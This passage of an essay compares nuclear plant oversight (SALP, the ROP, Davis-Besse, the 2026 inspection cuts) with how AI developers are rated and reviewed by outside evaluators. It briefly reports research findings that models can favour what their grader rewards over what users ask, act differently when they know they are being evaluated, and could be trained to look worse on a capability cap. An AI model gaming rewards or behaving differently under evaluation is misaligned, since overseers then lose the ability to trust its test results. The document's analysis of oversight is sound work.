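In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked slowly for years and eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. An accident at the plant in 1985 had led to the senior managers' meetings, and the plant had been under the ROP for almost two years when the cavity was found.

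The indicators were badly suited to finding such a problem. None measured corrosion, and the closest one, for coolant leaks, turns White only when leakage exceeds half the limit in the plant's license. A much smaller leak can still destroy steel if it lasts long enough.

The NRC had some warning of this weakness. Before the trial, its staff had tested the proposed indicators on 17 reactors that senior managers had already classified as superior, average, declining or on the Watch List. The indicators generally distinguished the best from the worst but did less well with average plants, and Davis-Besse was one of the average plants in the test. They also missed some poor performers with design problems, as at Millstone. The NRC expected inspectors to catch those cases.

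The ROP encourages companies to look for old design faults by not counting a fault toward a plant's column if the company found it voluntarily and fixes it promptly. The NRC still inspects the repair. This exemption is a sensible answer to the worry that companies get worse grades for being candid, but it works only if they look for faults. At Davis-Besse, neither the company nor the inspectors recognized the damage in time.

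The designers also assumed that poor management would show up in the indicators or in serious findings, so the NRC would not need to assess it separately. In 1999 the commissioners told the staff to stop studying how to add up the risk from many small problems. Davis-Besse suggests that Commissioner Rogers was right to worry about gradual losses of safety margin.

### Nearly everything is Green

GAO's figures show that the NRC rarely used the other colors. Of more than 4,000 inspection findings from 2001 to 2005, about 97 percent were Green, 86 were White, and 12 were Yellow or Red. Of more than 30,000 indicator reports, 156 were outside Green, or about one in 200. The White threshold started at the worst 5 percent of plants, so few Whites were likely, and companies improved further once they knew what the NRC was counting. King reports that the yearly number of indicators outside Green was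 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in the 15 years before.

This may be good news about the plants, but it makes the indicators of little use for predicting which plant will get worse next. GAO concluded that the ROP still did not catch early signs of decline well enough.

The NRC tried to fill this gap with "cross-cutting issues", weaknesses that can affect several cornerstones at once. They cover human performance, how well a company finds and fixes its problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. After Davis-Besse, the NRC could open a cross-cutting issue if at least four findings in a year shared a theme and its staff were not satisfied with the company's response. In 2006 the NRC increased its attention to safety culture, meaning how far an organization puts safety ahead of its other goals. Some in the industry complained that this would bring subjectivity back,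 while others hoped it would provide earlier warnings.

The evidence for the earlier warnings was weak. GAO had found that poorly performing plants also tended to have trouble with human performance and with fixing their problems. But those troubles did not necessarily come before the poor performance, and in 2014 the NRC staff concluded that cross-cutting issues had not been a precursor to decline. They raised the minimum to six findings and dropped the questions that called for judgment, because regions had applied them inconsistently. A company now gets a formal cross-cutting issue only when the same theme appears in three reviews in a row, at six-month intervals. The rule is now more predictable, but it is also slow, and slowness was one of the main complaints about SALP.

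Regional differences also returned. King writes that the gap between regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013, largely because inspectors disagreed about what was "more than minor". Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the staff still thought the screening questions were too open to interpretation.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens. From July 2025, inspectors generally aimed for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of an average number. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved much larger changes, which together cut baseline inspection by about 38 percent. A typical two-reactor site had been getting 2,012 hours a year, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250.

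The NRC also changed what inspectors write down. In *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis describes new numerical thresholds for deciding whether a problem is more than minor. The NRC expects to document fewer Green findings as a result, although companies must still correct every violation. Security inspection fell by about half, according to the firm's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 companies will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes.

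King defends the cuts by arguing that plants had become much safer since 2000 while inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent. Several procedures took a lot of time and found very little. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that every site keeps its two resident inspectors and that the remaining effort will go where the risks are greatest. These arguments are reasonable, particularly for cutting procedures that overlapped.

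But King also concedes that nobody can calculate how many hours of inspection a given level of safety requires. A procedure that finds little may be a waste of time, or it may be one reason companies keep that part of the plant in order. At least one staff member formally objected to the new screening rules, and the NRC has not published the objection. The staff had also planned to overhaul the indicators first and then cut inspection where better indicators could replace it. They dropped the overhaul after companies told them that the NRC already had the data it needed, but went ahead with the cuts. The NRC is also ending the separate procedure for checking the companies' indicator data and moving parts of it into other inspections.

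The commissioners did restore one inspection, in which a team examines how a company finds and fixes its problems. The staff had wanted to send the team only in response to trouble. Obadina and Siwy report in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the team will now visit every three years, with two members instead of four, and look at one area instead of four. This was probably the right inspection to save, since the worst fault at Salem was failure to fix known problems.

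The commissioners also said that the staff could increase inspection again if safety declined significantly (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Noticing a decline will be difficult, because a fall in findings after 2026 could mean safer plants, stricter screening or fewer people looking. Green findings reached their low point in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors away, and rose again once inspections recovered. Scram counts do not depend on inspectors in this way, and they rose slightly toward the end of King's data, which run to 2024.

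## Rating AI developers in light of SALP

Nonprofits and university researchers grade AI developers, but no US agency grades them the way the NRC graded nuclear plants. No published work appears to apply SALP or the ROP to these ratings, so the comparison is an argument from two separate records, not an established finding.

### Three ratings

The AI developer rating most similar to SALP is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they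 chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got 2.28, and Google DeepMind got 2.01.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead used a checklist of 100 indicators to score 13 companies on what they disclose about one of their main models. Seven companies wrote the reports on their own models, and the index team, based mostly at Stanford, wrote the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

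SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.

| Rating | Who grades | Evidence | Scale | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents, news reports, company survey | A+ to F | July 2026 |
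| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | Disclosures about one model per company | 0 to 100 | December 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI staff | Published safety frameworks | Percentage | July 2026 |

None of these ratings has legal force. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the intended consequence of its index as "reputational pressure". A SALP grade also changed how much the NRC inspected a plant. Publicity alone has not stopped Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, although they might have weakened them further without the ratings.

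Governments have binding powers over developers, but they don't use these ratings to exercise them. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws. The institute gives its experts these laws only as background. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The department didn't need a grade to do this, just as the NRC didn't need one to close a plant.

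### One company under two ratings

xAI, which develops the Grok models, shows how much a result depends on what the graders count. It scored 14 out of 100 on the transparency checklist in December 2025, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* ranks among the lowest scores in the index's history. In the Safety Index for the same winter, xAI came fourth out of eight.

The checklist covered one model, Grok 3, and xAI had disclosed nothing about the model's training data or risks. The Safety Index experts graded the whole company, and xAI had published a safety framework, which its Chinese competitors had not. Fourth place was also less impressive than it sounds, since four of the eight companies had a D.

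By summer 2026 xAI had dropped to seventh out of nine, with an F. Its conduct was probably one reason, since the experts cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual abuse images of children. But the institute had also added an indicator for safety incidents, a new expert had joined the panel, and xAI had for the first time failed to return the institute's survey. The grade combines all of these changes, so readers cannot tell how much worse xAI itself had become. SALP's changing labels caused a similar problem.

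### Do the graders agree?

The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from experts who all chose C or from a panel split between A's and F's. The published comments show at least one disagreement of principle, over companies with little record on whistleblowing. Some experts found hardly anything to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute could publish the spread of grades without naming the experts.

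A small disagreement among experts can change a company's overall grade. Suppose four experts grade a domain and one raises OpenAI's grade by a full letter. The domain average rises by 0.25 and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.04. That would take OpenAI from 2.28 to 2.32, past the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's report lists OpenAI's current overall grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

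The institute rounds scores down in the table. If it rounded to the nearest letter value instead, Anthropic would have a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek, two of the three companies with an F, would have a D-.

Raters should disagree less when using the checklist, because it is easier to establish whether a company has disclosed something than whether its safety work deserves a C or a D. The evidence is still uneven, as it was for the SALP boards, because some companies described their own practices while researchers compiled the information for others.

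### What a low score means

An F in the Safety Index can mean that a company did something harmful or that the experts had almost nothing to read. xAI's F for current harms mostly reflects harmful conduct, while Mistral's F for governance rests largely on missing evidence. SALP's "N" had the same ambiguity, but an F for missing evidence at least encourages companies to disclose more.

The transparency score has a clearer meaning, but it doesn't measure safety. A company could earn points by disclosing that it does very little testing. Scores are also hard to compare over time. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average fell significantly, to 40. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added four companies. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney,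 scored 14 each, and without them the average would have been about 45.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best practices from all 12 frameworks would still score only 54 percent in SaferAI's ratings, three times the median. The whole industry may be careless, or the scores may be low because the criteria come from older industries and the field is young. The institute's experts use SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence when they grade safety frameworks for the Safety Index, so the two ratings of those frameworks are not independent. The NRC's comparison of SALP grades with its performance indicators had the same weakness.

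### Who controls the evaluators

All three ratings rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or assess how much they invest in protecting their models from theft. Millstone's good SALP grades had a similar gap.

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with staff-like access to an AI company, could fill some of this gap. They are the nearest equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors, but the balance of power is reversed, because they need the company's permission to be there.

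On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

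OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each gets access according to its task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

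Publication rules matter as much as access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm a point and explain how redactions weaken its report, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

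There is already some evidence that assessors can disagree with a company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that those models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's own early-warning thresholds. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. But METR had no power to require a response and no equivalent of the ROP's Action Matrix.

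Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The November review shows that these ties do not prevent all criticism, though it cannot show what criticism they might soften.

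Money is another source of influence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Nuclear licensees have also paid for most of the NRC's budget since the early 1990s, through fees required by Congress. The important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes, while a licensee could not choose or dismiss its inspectors.

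Reuters also learned that the companies had discussed barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to apply one standard to several companies, which even the regional offices of a single agency found difficult under SALP.

### How outsiders use the grades, and how late they come

Journalists reduce the Safety Index to its letter grades, much as they reduced SALP to its numbers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to business readers as a question about their suppliers, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs. There is little evidence so far that a developer has lost a contract because of its grade. Evidence of SALP's financial effects was similarly limited.

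The grades can also push companies toward the graders' views. One indicator in the Safety Index is whether a company filled in the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to sign and still take safety seriously. Southern Nuclear made a similar complaint about SALP, but this pressure matters less because the institute has much less leverage than the NRC did.

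The Safety Index is fast by SALP's standards. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and published in July. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and the government suspended it within days, so the grades could not reflect the suspension, even though the report's introduction discusses it. The transparency checklist was slower. Its December 2025 edition scored OpenAI on o3, although the company had released GPT-5 in August.

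Embedded assessors should be quicker, because they can watch a model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, since a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. But even assessors with deep access take time to publish. METR's review appeared 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it covered, which is more than twice the NRC's target for a SALP report.

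### A limit based on perplexity

The NRC replaced SALP with numerical thresholds, and OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. The proposed yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

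Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If a model gives the words in a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

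The measure is cheap, it doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, and companies can publish it without revealing much about how they built a model. OpenAI had already released figures for its own models, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate.

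But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a cap, a developer would want its model to score worse at prediction than it could. That may be easy, because training a model to be a helpful assistant can make it worse at predicting ordinary web text while making it more useful.

He also argued that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. According to Apollo Research, its work with OpenAI showed that as this training continues, models can increasingly favor what their grader rewards over what users ask for. A limit on perplexity might therefore steer developers toward a riskier method. Some in the nuclear industry feared a similar side effect from counting manual scrams.

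It is also unclear where to set the limits. Nobody has an equivalent of the NRC's accident models that would convert perplexity into a probability of disaster. The proposal would still require judgment, because someone would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate". OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to the limit, so neither is a neutral judge of it.

Thresholds can also go out of date quickly. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule based on that number alone would seem to miss those models.

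### How reactors differ from AI developers

The NRC compared about 110 reactors, most of which were built to a few basic designs and ran for years with little change. That gave it enough data to set the White threshold at roughly the worst 5 percent of plants. The Safety Index covers nine companies, too few for a 5 percent threshold, and their products change several times a year. But a single team could examine nine companies far more closely than the NRC could 110 reactors, and might avoid the regional differences that were a problem in SALP.

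A nuclear plant also has an NRC-approved design basis that inspectors can check it against. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The Safety Index experts criticized Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. A nuclear licensee could not relax its design basis just because another plant had. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it.

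Risk models are the largest gap. An engineer can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the chance of core damage from decades of data on how pumps fail and what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Apollo's work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior, a problem that does not arise when inspecting a pump.

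These differences weaken the case for copying the ROP more than they weaken the criticisms of SALP. The ROP's thresholds and set responses require a measure that tracks the danger, and no such measure exists yet for AI developers. SALP's problems, including inconsistent graders, ambiguous grades and dependence on the company being graded, can cause trouble in any industry.

### The case for expert judgment

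If nobody can measure the main risks well, experts will have to judge them. Commissioner Rogers made a similar argument for SALP, and the argument is stronger for AI than it was for reactors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats much of the subject as unsolved, and its 29 authors include a member of the Safety Index panel and several people from SaferAI. A checklist or a perplexity score would be more consistent than a panel, but it could still be wrong about what matters.

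But evaluators can be open about how they reach their judgments. Cotra, who works at METR, wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator has been incompetent or too friendly. She has an interest in METR's success, but her proposal would also expose METR's work to criticism. She acknowledges that the proposal has limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Companies will also want to keep some evidence secret, as OpenAI's terms with Apollo already allow.
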